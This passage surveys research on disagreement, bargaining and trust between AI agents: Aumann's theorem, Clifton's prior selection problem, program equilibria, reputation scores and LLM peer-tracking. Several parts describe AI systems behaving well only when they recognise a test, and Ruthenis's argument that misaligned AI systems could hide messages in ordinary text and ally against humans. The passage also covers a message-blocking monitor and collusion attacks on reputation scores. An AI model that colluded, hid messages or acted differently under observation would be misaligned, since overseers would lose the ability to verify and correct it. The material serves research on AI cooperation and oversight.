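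An example adapted from Aumann shows how much this condition matters. A program has a fault in one of four modules, all equally likely. Modules 1 and 4 are written in C, and two agents want to know whether the fault is in C code. The first agent's test shows whether the fault is in modules 1–2 or modules 3–4. The second agent's test shows only whether it is in module 4. The fault is in module 1, so the first agent narrows it down to modules 1 and 2 and assigns a probability of 1/2 to the fault being in C code. The second agent rules out only module 4 and assigns 1/3.

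Each agent can work out the other's number, yet they disagree. They can disagree because the second agent still thinks the fault might be in module 3, and if it were, the first agent would not know whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1.

Now they announce their numbers in turn. The first agent announces 1/2, which it would have done whatever its test showed. The second announces 1/3, so each knows that the other has ruled out module 4. If the fault were in module 3, the first agent would now be certain that the fault was not in C code. Instead it announces 1/2 again, so the second agent rules out module 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. They agree even though neither has described its test results.

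The proof similarly considers all the situations that the agents' common knowledge leaves open. The first agent's possible observations divide these situations into groups. If its posterior is commonly known to be q₁, it must be q₁ in every group, so the event's probability across all the situations is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second agent gives q₂. With a common prior, the event has only one probability across those situations, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal. An agent's posterior could differ between groups if it weren't common knowledge, and q₁ and q₂ could both be correct but different if the agents had different priors.

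Aumann notes that two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are. So the theorem does not show that agents who doubt each other's reports should agree. It also does not apply to the two reviewers if 90% and 10% are their true priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. On that view, what an agent saw in training counts as information, and the reviewers could in principle trace their disagreement back to it. In practice, an agent usually can't list what it learned in training or identify where it learned it.

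### When shared evidence does not settle the question

Even if the reviewers do have different priors, a large amount of shared evidence will lead them to agree, provided both know exactly how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even slight doubt about that relationship can leave a lasting disagreement.

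Suppose two agents watch an automated test run repeatedly on a program that may be faulty. The first agent starts with a 1/3 probability that the program is faulty, and the second starts with 2/3. The first is almost certain that the test fails about 70% of the time on a faulty program and 30% of the time on a sound one. The second is almost certain that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each gives a 1% chance that the test is uninformative, in which case any failure rate is equally likely whether or not the program is faulty.

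If the test fails 70% of the time in the long run, the first agent becomes nearly certain that the program is faulty. The second finds that this rate fits neither of its figures, concludes that the test is uninformative, and returns to its prior of 2/3. At a long-run rate of 72%, the second becomes nearly certain and the first returns to 1/3. At 60%, both return to their priors. The agents' beliefs always end up at least 1/3 apart, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that their final beliefs differ whatever sequence of results they observe.

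Each agent expects to learn the truth and expects the other to misread the same data. Both learn the test's failure rate, so they agree on its future results and disagree only about what that rate means.

This takes a lot of data, however. After 100 runs with 70 failures, both agents are nearly certain that the program is faulty, because the results fit 72% almost as well as 70%. If each agent treats any rate within half a percentage point of its own figure as a match, the second agent needs roughly 20,000 runs to give up on the test. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when the uncertainty is small enough, agents' beliefs stay close together for long periods before they separate. The form of the uncertainty matters too. In one standard family of cases, disagreement persists if the probability of surprising failure rates falls off slowly, but disappears if that probability falls off as quickly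 as in a normal distribution. For agents that meet briefly and share little data, different priors are probably a more common cause of disagreement than this effect.

### Is it a mistake to discount those who disagree?

The best argument for discounting sources that disagree is that a listener's existing beliefs are often its only evidence for judging a source. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of a paediatrician who claims that cow's milk has no nutrition. A parent would be right to take her other advice less seriously. The two reviewers also follow probability theory exactly, given what each believes. An agent using ordinary Bayesian updating could even arrive at O'Connor and Weatherall's distance rule, if it had suitable beliefs about how often distant sources report false results.

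Discounting also protects a group when some of its members are biased. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent tests only the worse option and reports inflated results. The other agents do better if they give less weight to sources whose evidence looks improbable to them. Olsson adds that discussions that polarise a group often still leave it closer to the truth overall.

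In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Cowen and Hanson argue that merely knowing someone's opinion gives a powerful summary of everything that person knows. An agent ignores much of this information if it discounts another's opinion by treating disagreement as a sign of the other's unreliability, but never of its own. Both reviewers conclude that the other is probably guessing, and both are wrong. Their calculation doesn't favour either reviewer, since each has used its own belief as the standard.

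This objection is strongest when the agents have similar training and access to evidence. It is weaker when the listener has good reason to think it knows more, for example because it has run the program and the other agent has only read the code.

A reviewer can easily discount a surprising report twice by mistake. When the first reviewer hears "unsafe", the correct calculation lowers its confidence in safety from 90% to 61%. If it first lowers its trust in the source to 32% and then uses that figure to weigh the same report, its confidence in safety falls only to 82%. It has then used the surprise once to lower its trust in the source and again to discount what the source said.

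Discounting is also harder to justify when an agent offers evidence that others can check. In O'Connor and Weatherall's main simulations, every result is genuine, so any discount loses good information. The sceptic that stopped listening could have tested B itself and learned more from ten trials than it will ever accept from the believer. It could also have listened to an agent whose view was between theirs. With m = 2, a sceptic at 0.36 ignores an agent at 0.88, but a result from an agent at 0.60 would move it about half as far as it would under full trust. O'Connor and Weatherall similarly suggest that a neutral group could review the evidence on Lyme disease, because each side might accept findings from people whose views are closer to its own.

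They also propose judging a source by whether its results persistently differ from those of most other sources, instead of by whether the listener agrees with it. This would catch a biased agent without necessarily splitting the group, but it works only if most sources are sound and don't share the same mistake. Among agents with outdated training data, the one with current information would look unreliable, much as a valid model name looked like an error to BugBot.

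## Bargainers who hold different models of their situation

Suppose two companies dispute a payment of 1 unit, and each has an AI agent negotiate on its behalf. If the agents can't agree on how to divide the payment, the companies go to court, where the winner takes all of it and each side pays 0.1 units in costs. A trial would waste 0.2 units altogether, so there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to a trial. But the first agent puts its company's chance of winning at 0.7, and the second puts its own company's chance at 0.6.

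The first agent expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a trial and will not settle for less. The second expects 0.5. These minimum demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both.

| Chances of winning | First agent's minimum | Second agent's minimum | Divisions that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own estimate (0.7 and 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| A shared estimate (0.55 and 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.35 | First agent gets 0.45 to 0.65 |

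If p₁ and p₂ are the agents' estimates of their own chances, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs, a deal is possible only if

p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ c₁ + c₂.

In this case the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2. If the shared estimate is correct, a trial gives the agents 0.45 and 0.35 on average, and both would have done better by splitting the payment 0.55 to 0.45. Their objectives conflict, but they fail to reach a deal because their beliefs differ.

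The example follows the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. In *Collaborative game specification* (2021), Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, summarises two of Fearon's answers. States may be unwilling to disclose private information about their strength or resolve, or unable to promise credibly that they won't attack before an opponent grows stronger. AI agents could also disagree because their developers gave them different priors, which Aumann's theorem does not cover.

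### The prior selection problem

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers principals who each deploy an agent to act for them. Clifton argues that, for two reasons, the agents can fail to cooperate even if the principals agree on a standard of fairness, such as maximising the sum of their payoffs, and let their agents punish departures from it.

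Several arrangements may count as fair. In Clifton's example, two agents repeatedly decide which of them gives way. If they take turns, the first agent's payoff averages 1.75 and the second's averages 0.5. If the first gives way twelve times for every seven times the second does, each averages about 0.9. Either arrangement works when both agents follow it, but agents that follow different ones will sometimes collide.

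The other reason is the *prior selection problem*. An agent needs probabilities for things it can't observe about its counterpart, such as whether the counterpart is bluffing. The standard theory of such games assumes that both sides start with the same probabilities, but separately built agents may not.

Clifton illustrates this with an example in which one agent threatens to do damage unless another, the target, pays it. Only some agents can bind themselves to carry out a threat. Suppose the target would lose 2 by paying and 10 if the threat were carried out. It should then pay if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threat is binding.

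The threatening agent can bind itself to carry out a threat. It assumes that targets put the chance that it can do so at 30%, so it expects the target to pay and makes a binding threat. The target actually puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the threatening agent does the damage, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had used 30%, the target would have paid, and if both had used 10%, the threatening agent would have expected a refusal and made no threat. A common prior therefore prevents the damage, but the target can still be extorted.

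Clifton supports the argument with worked examples and does not test actual systems. He adds that agents might disagree about more than a few probabilities and model their situation as entirely different games.

### Why reports and behaviour may not reveal beliefs

The two agents in the payment dispute could try telling each other their estimates and averaging them. The first agent puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and the second agent puts it at 0.4, so honest reports would give a shared estimate of 0.55. But if the first agent reports 0.9, the average rises to 0.65, which increases its share of a settlement based on that average. The second agent likewise has an incentive to report a lower number than it believes. Their reports are cheap talk, and each has reason to distrust the other's motives.

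Honesty might not be enough either, because an agent that believes its counterpart's report is sincere may still conclude that the counterpart has misread the case, as the two honest code reviewers did when each decided that the other was guessing.

An agent can try to infer its counterpart's beliefs and objectives from its behaviour, but different beliefs and objectives can produce the same behaviour. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Clifton calls a model of another agent *unidentifiable* if no amount of data from the given setting can show which policy that other agent follows. Weak identifiability is the broader problem that the available data may not distinguish well between rival explanations.

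Clifton's example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot worth 1. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose the responder considers any offer below 0.4 unfair. It might reject such an offer because it dislikes unfair treatment or because it expects a rejection to bring better offers later. Clifton represents the strength of these two motives with the numbers F and I, respectively. The responder accepts an unfair offer only if the offer exceeds F + I.

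A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 behaves exactly like one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15, because both reject offers below 0.2. A proposer can't tell them apart by watching them play.

The difference matters if the proposer and responder then play a game that both know will not be repeated. The responder no longer has a reputation to build, so only F counts. The first kind of responder accepts anything above 0.15, and the second accepts anything above 0.05. An offer just above 0.15 leaves the proposer about 0.85 for certain, while an offer just above 0.05 leaves it about 0.95, but only if the responder is of the second kind. The low offer is therefore better if the proposer thinks the probability that the responder is of the second kind exceeds 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5%.

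In Clifton's example, the responder is of the first kind, but the proposer starts out 90% sure it is of the second. The proposer makes the low offer, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing. More observations of the earlier games would not have changed the proposer's mind. It would have made the higher offer if its prior had been 50%.

The failure occurs only if the prior is lopsided, as Clifton acknowledges, and watching the responder play one-off games could have revealed which kind of responder it was. But bargainers often have reason to hide what they believe. If an agent in the payment dispute turns down 0.45, its counterpart may be unable to tell whether it is mistakenly confident of winning or bluffing to get a better offer.

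### Agreeing on a model before bargaining

In Clifton's proposed remedy, *collaborative game specification*, agents agree on a model of their situation before they agree on a deal. Each agent reports its model. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them, perhaps by averaging, and choose their actions by applying an agreed rule to the result. If the reports are too far apart, each agent falls back on its own model, and that risk discourages agents from lying in their reports.

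Suppose the agents in the payment dispute will average their estimates only if they differ by at most 0.4. Honest estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 pass. If the second agent is honest, the first could report 0.8 and still pass, but if each exaggerates by 0.1, the gap grows to 0.5 and they go to court. A stricter limit would leave less room for exaggeration but would also reject more honest disagreements. Clifton accepts that some failures are unavoidable, because agents that always averaged their estimates would have no reason to report them truthfully.

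The first agent must also be willing to act on the combined estimate, even though it expects 0.6 from a trial and only about 0.55 from the settlement. Clifton justifies this by arguing that developers can test their agents in many simulated situations, learn how much the agents' estimates vary, and train an agent to follow a procedure that does better on average than trusting its own estimate.

Clifton ran a toy simulation of two agents that each see the payoffs of a game with random errors and decide whether to give way. Without communication, both refuse to give way a quarter of the time. Agents that combine their reports share one model of the payoffs, so they avoid this outcome unless one rejects the other's report. Clifton ran the simulation 1,000 times, but he let each agent choose from only four levels of exaggeration and set the threshold for rejecting a report by trial and error.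 The simulation illustrates how combining reports could work, but it is not evidence that AI systems could do this in real negotiations.

Real agents would need to write down models of far more complicated situations, and their developers would have to adopt compatible procedures. A less demanding option from Clifton's earlier paper is for developers to agree only on how their agents turn shared data into probabilities in high-stakes encounters. Under either option, the developers still have to coordinate with each other. Clifton also warns that an inaccurate shared model can make conflict worse. For example, agents that underestimate the risk of false alarms might agree to put nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers.

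### Contracts that let later evidence decide

Bargainers who can't resolve a disagreement can sometimes bet on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who will share a cake whose colour they haven't seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, while Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If they agree to halve it, each gets 20. If they agree that a red cake goes entirely to Alice and a green one entirely to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

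Critch and Russell prove a general rule for an agent that serves several principals with different beliefs. A contract is *Pareto-optimal* if no other contract would make one principal better off, by that principal's own estimate, without making another worse off. Under such a contract, the agent judges each principal's prospects using that principal's own world model, and multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this model assigned to the evidence observed so far.

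If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, compared with 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200 for halving it. No agent with fixed weights could give both principals an expected value of 27. Fixed weights are enough only when the principals have the same beliefs, as in an earlier theorem by Harsanyi.

A contract of this kind could settle the payment dispute. Suppose an independent expert will examine the disputed facts at little cost, and both agents think a court would reach the same verdict as the expert. They could agree to give the whole payment to whichever side the expert supports. Because they disagree about the facts, the first agent expects 0.7 from this bet and the second expects 0.6. Both therefore prefer it to a trial, although the same disagreement ruled out every fixed division.

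Some of the gain may exist only in the bargainers' expectations. Halving the cake gives Alice and Bob a combined value of 40, while their bet gives them only 30 whatever the colour is. Each accepts the bet because each expects to win. The payment dispute has no such loss, because the total amount of money is the same however the agents divide it.

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs, so their theorem doesn't show how to get them to report those beliefs honestly. The contract also depends on the losing side honouring it after the evidence comes in. The paper proves the theorem but includes no experiments.

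### Reading each other's code

An agent that can read its counterpart's code might be able to check in advance whether the counterpart will keep a promise. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a common version of this game, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

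Tennenholtz had the players submit programs that read each other before acting. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. Two copies get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else gets at most 1 because the opponent's CliqueBot defects.

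Separately built agents are unlikely to have identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if its opponent's code differed by even a comment. Researchers therefore designed programs that look for a proof of what their opponent will do. The agents in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) can cooperate with programs unlike themselves, but never cooperate when the opponent defects.

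One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that a proof system that can show a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim itself. Let P be the claim that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the copies find that proof and cooperate.

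Other pairings are harder to predict. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found programs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and the reverse. Duclaux and colleagues settled one open case, in which DupocBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The second program cooperates, but DupocBot defects because it finds no proof of that cooperation within its limit.

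These are mathematical results about small programs that can read each other completely, whereas users can often question a deployed language model without seeing its internal workings. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its actions without changing what the other observes, the possible stable outcomes are the same as if neither could observe anything. A program that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could hide its other actions in this way. Duclaux and colleagues also found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma simulations.

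Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models that read and write such programs. They first gave models 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

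In one experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. The experiment covered two games with full access to the opponent's code, but agents could not inspect the model that wrote the code, which could replace it in the next round.

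Programs that can read each other's code may still make incompatible demands. If one demands at least 0.6 of the payment and the other at least 0.5, they will go to court even if each understands the other's code perfectly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies such coordination failures and notes that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria. Owners may also refuse to reveal their code, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cautions that requiring them to do so may be impractical.

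### Would systems with different goals ally?

Some people hope that distrust between advanced AI systems would protect humans. If several systems had goals that conflicted with people's, those goals would probably also conflict with each other, so people could have the systems supervise one another. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* suggests more generally that a world with several powerful systems tends to be safer than a world with one.

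In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues against relying on people's ability to play AI systems off against each other. He expects powerful AI systems to communicate with each other faster and more precisely than with people. If people offer one system a reward for betraying another, the two systems can discuss the offer many times before people resume negotiating, and the second system can make a better offer. Ruthenis compares this to a tribe that tries to turn two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they negotiate constantly and end up dividing its land.

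Ruthenis also describes three ways highly capable systems might cooperate more closely. They might reason so similarly that each could predict the others without communicating, or hide messages in ordinary text. They might also inspect each other's code and build a joint successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. People could not join such an agreement because they could not verify the successor's goals. Ruthenis admits that each system might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but expects them to manage this risk as states manage treaties. Under Critch and Russell's theorem, however, a fixed weighted sum is generally not the best agreement for systems that also hold different beliefs.

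The strongest reply comes from a reader in the discussion under Ruthenis's essay, who argues that some systems would probably share some human goals and would form a natural coalition with people. Systems with unrelated goals might ally against that coalition, but only out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. The reader adds that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that some Native American peoples fared much better than others, partly because of which power they sided with. Ruthenis concedes that this argument is stronger than the one he set out to refute, but asks how often colonised peoples ended up better off.

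Ruthenis assumes that people have failed to align any of the systems, while the reader assumes that people have partly aligned some of them. The two also disagree about how much communication achieves. Faster negotiation gives systems more chances to find a deal, but they still need some way to check each other's claims and enforce the deal. Ruthenis's case is strongest if AI systems can verify one another and people can't verify any of them.

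Another reader doubts that the systems would have the opportunity to conspire. Operators could run them as services that handle one request at a time and keep no memory of it, so a system would not know whom it was dealing with or whether anyone was watching. This objection would not apply to agents that keep records and work together for long periods. Language-model agents with incompatible instructions do sometimes agree to truces, but both sides of the dispute make predictions about much more capable systems and support them with analogies rather than experiments.

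## Reputation scores built from experience and from witnesses

In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Stephen Marsh proposed that a software agent could store its trust in another agent as a number between −1 and 1. The agent would weight that number by what it stood to gain from cooperating, and cooperate if the result exceeded a threshold that rose with the risk.

Later researchers gave the number a firmer meaning by making it a probability. Suppose a buyer agent hires supplier agents to answer research questions and keeps a record of how each one performs. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such a record into a score. If a supplier has given r good answers and s bad ones, its score is

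(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A supplier with 8 good answers and 2 bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is the probability that its next answer will be good if its success rate stays the same and the buyer at first considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. A supplier with no record scores 0.5, and one good answer raises that to only 0.67.

The score does not show how much evidence it is based on. A supplier with 80 good answers and 20 bad ones scores 0.79, only slightly more than one with 8 and 2. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents, therefore adds a measure of confidence, the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen distance of the score. For a distance of 0.1, the buyer's confidence is about 58% after 8 good answers and 2 bad ones, and about 99% after 80 and 20. If confidence is too low, the buyer asks other agents about their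 experience with the supplier.

### Discounting a witness

If the buyer fully trusts a witness, it can add the witness's counts to its own. It must not count the same experience twice, which could happen if two witnesses repeat one agent's report.

To discount a witness, Jøsang and Ismail divide any record of r good outcomes and s bad ones into three shares: belief, r/(r + s + 2); disbelief, s/(r + s + 2); and uncertainty, 2/(r + s + 2). A record of 8 good outcomes and 2 bad ones gives 2/3 belief, 1/6 disbelief and 1/6 uncertainty.

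Suppose the witness has this record with the buyer and reports that a supplier also gave 8 good answers and 2 bad ones. The buyer multiplies the belief and disbelief in the report by its belief in the witness. This leaves 4/9 belief and 1/9 disbelief, and the remaining 4/9 becomes uncertainty. To convert these shares back into counts, the buyer divides belief and disbelief by uncertainty and doubles the results, which gives 2 good answers and 0.5 bad ones. The ten reported answers count as 2.5, and the supplier's score is 3/4.5, or 0.67, instead of 0.75.

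In general, if the witness's own record is r₁ and s₁ and it reports r₂ and s₂, the buyer counts

r′ = 2r₁r₂/D and s′ = 2r₁s₂/D, where D = (s₁ + 2)(r₂ + s₂ + 2) + 2r₁.

The rule limits how much a witness can achieve by exaggerating. If the witness above reported a million good answers, the buyer would still count fewer than 4. A witness with no record has no influence, and one with a terrible record has almost none. But the buyer never treats praise from a witness with a terrible record as a bad sign, whereas a distrustful listener in Olsson's simulations would.

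Jøsang and Ismail's system weights a witness's reports by its general reputation, which mostly reflects how well it treats its own trading partners. An agent that treats its partners well can still be careless or dishonest when it rates others.

### Checking a witness against what happened next

Teacy and colleagues judge a witness only by its past reports. When the witness reports 8 good answers and 2 bad ones from a supplier, the implied score is 0.75, which is in the range 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer looks up every job it gave to a supplier the witness had placed in this range. Suppose there were 10 such jobs and 7 went well. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 54% chance that the true rate for these jobs is between 0.6 and 0.8. The buyer takes 0.54 as the witness's accuracy.

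The buyer then moves 54% of the way from knowing nothing to accepting the report. The score implied by the report becomes 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.25, or about 0.64, and the buyer widens the uncertainty around it in the same way. The result is equivalent to about 2.1 good answers and 0.8 bad ones. The table repeats the calculation for other witnesses that make the same report.

| Jobs that went well after similar reports | Witness's accuracy | Good and bad answers counted | Supplier's score |
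|---|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 0.54 | 2.1 and 0.8 | 0.64 |
| No such jobs yet | 0.20 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.08 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 2 out of 10 | 0.01 | Almost none | 0.50 |

The third witness seems to rate harshly, since every supplier it rated at around 0.75 did well. A buyer could learn to read its 0.75 as closer to 0.9. TRAVOS instead discards most of the report, because it measures whether reports are accurate and this one is probably inaccurate.

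Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 suppliers and 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied by reversing the score. They compared TRAVOS with an extended version of the beta system that ignores reports far from the average. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's errors were no larger than the beta system's and shrank as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses. When all 20 lied, both systems did worse than a buyer that assumed a score of 0.5 for every supplier.

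A buyer that checks its witnesses can still do worse than if it had relied only on its own experience. This sometimes happened when half the witnesses lied and the buyer had only 10 past dealings with each, but it did not happen with 20.

### When the witness means something else by "good"

All these calculations assume that the witness and the buyer would classify the same answer in the same way. Teacy and colleagues state this assumption. Jøsang and Ismail deny that an agent has any objective reputation, but their system still adds ratings from different agents.

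Suppose the witness wants fast answers and the buyer wants accurate ones. Of the ten answers a supplier gave the witness, eight were fast and four were correct. The witness reports 8 good and 2 bad, for a score of 0.75. By the buyer's standard, the record is 4 good and 6 bad, for a score of 0.42. The witness is honest and has made no mistake, but its report misleads the buyer because the two agents have different objectives.

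If the buyer acts on several such reports, the suppliers will often disappoint, and TRAVOS will discount the witness. That protects the buyer, but the buyer also loses whatever the witness knows.

In the early 2010s, Andrew Koster, Jordi Sabater-Mir and Marco Schorlemmer developed *trust alignment*, a way to translate such reports instead. The buyer and the witness first compare their evaluations of partners both have dealt with, and the witness gives the facts behind each of its evaluations in a shared vocabulary. The buyer then uses a learning algorithm to find rules that connect the witness's evaluations and facts to the buyer's own evaluations. It applies these rules when the witness describes an agent the buyer does not know.

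For example, the shared cases might show that suppliers the witness calls good are accurate 80% of the time if they cite sources and 40% of the time if they don't. Suppose the witness then recommends a new supplier because it answers within a minute, and mentions that it cites no sources. The buyer should expect about 40% accuracy, however strongly the witness recommends the supplier.

Learning to translate a witness's evaluations requires enough shared partners, and strangers may have none. The witness must also report the facts honestly, even though the buyer no longer has to share its opinion of them. If the witness does disclose the facts, the buyer may do better to ignore the evaluation and apply its own standard to them. The evaluation is most useful when it reflects something the witness noticed that the shared vocabulary can't express.

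### How agents defeat a score

A newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, the same as a supplier with five good answers and five bad ones. If buyers only hire suppliers with higher scores, the newcomer never gets the chance to earn one. But a generous starting score helps agents with bad records start over. A supplier with 2 good answers and 8 bad ones has a score of 0.25 and can double it by changing its name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents can't change identity, which in practice requires something like a registry that ties each agent to its owner.

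Agents can also raise their reputations by praising each other. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Systems that ignore unusual reports fail when most witnesses are colluding. Teacy and colleagues point out that this is a particular danger when the agent being rated is a newcomer, because the only witnesses may be those with a reason to lie. A dishonest witness can also claim experience it never had. In one of their examples, an agent has a score of 0.66 from about 800 outcomes. A witness that claims to have seen 10,000 outcomes, half of them bad, lowers the score to 0.51 unless the listener discounts the report.

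The men's honest sales before the fraud resemble the behaviour of the patient enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth until the stakes are high. Agents can also turn bad unintentionally, such as after a faulty update. Jøsang and Ismail account for change by giving older outcomes less weight. Before adding each new outcome, the buyer multiplies its existing counts by a factor between 0 and 1. The table shows a supplier that gives 100 good answers and then only bad ones.

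| | After 100 good answers | After 5 bad answers | After 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fading | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fading by a factor of 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Without fading, the buyer would still consider the supplier excellent after ten failures in a row. Fading makes the score fall quickly, but it also keeps a consistently good supplier from ever scoring above 0.92 and lets a bad one repair its reputation just as fast. TRAVOS does not use fading, and Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that its assumption of constant behaviour is often unsafe.

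Fading only helps after the first failures, so it comes too late if one failure is ruinous. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to outcomes of high-value transactions. If small jobs have a weight of 0.1, ten good ones produce a score of 0.67 instead of 0.92. An agent would then need a long run of small jobs, or some honest large ones, before buyers trusted it with much.

### Language models that keep track of their peers

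Researchers have begun to give language models a record of their peers' past performance. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, first tested whether language models use such a record. They trained small models on problems in which one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. Before each question, the model saw how both peers had answered five earlier ones. At test time, the researchers reversed the peers' behaviour, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer.

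When the peers explained their reasoning, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics problems and rose slightly on programming problems. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When both peers were wrong, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell to 48.7%, so it relied heavily on its peers, but it seems to have chosen between them by how convincing their current answers looked.

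Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the earlier rounds and writes a profile of its peers. In the second, it sees the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the earlier rounds. One version also rewards the model during training for naming the most reliable peer. When the steps were combined into one, the same reward reduced accuracy in mathematics from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave answers without reasoning. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

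The main experiments used four peers. In the harder version, one always answered correctly and the other three gave plausible wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Peers gave only their answers, and the model wrote the profile in its own words. The last column shows accuracy when the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer.

| Model | Alone | With peers but no record | With a profile of the peers | With a profile, after the trusted peer turned wrong |
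|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Only Qwen 3-4B was trained for the task. With the profile, GPT-5-mini answered one more question correctly, but the other three gained more. When all the peers were trying to answer correctly, the strongest models gained little or nothing.

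The last column shows the harm this trust can do. Gemini 3 Flash would have done far better alone than with a trusted peer that had started giving wrong answers. GPT-5-mini lost much less, perhaps because it checked the answers more carefully. Zhou and colleagues treat the drop in performance as evidence that the models use the profiles, and warn that a reliable peer may later fail or come under an attacker's control. Unlike a profile that simply calls a peer reliable, a beta score would leave some margin for error, since it would still be only 0.86 after five correct answers out of five.

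In the example Zhou and colleagues print, the answers from earlier rounds are not marked right or wrong, so the model has to judge them from its own knowledge. This may explain why the small models struggled on difficult material. Guessing would identify the reliable peer 25% of the time. Qwen 3-4B and the larger Qwen 3-8B identified it at least 82% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but only 40% to 53% of the time on graduate-level science questions. A model that judges its peers this way will also tend to trust peers that share its mistakes, much as O'Connor and Weatherall's sceptics trust only those who already agree with them.

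Multiple-choice questions have one right answer, so these experiments avoid the problem of a witness with different standards.

### Scoring the message before the sender

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, build a record of each sender from its individual messages. A monitoring system reads every message one agent sends another and estimates whether it is inaccurate, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

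The monitor runs the message through a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measures the model's *attention* rather than asking for its opinion. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of a text. Many parallel components, called heads, produce these weights, and He and colleagues found that different heads respond strongly to different kinds of faulty message. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one type of fault, and trained a simple statistical classifier for each type. If any classifier's score exceeds its threshold, the monitor blocks the message. When the factual score is borderline, a second model checks the claim with a web search.

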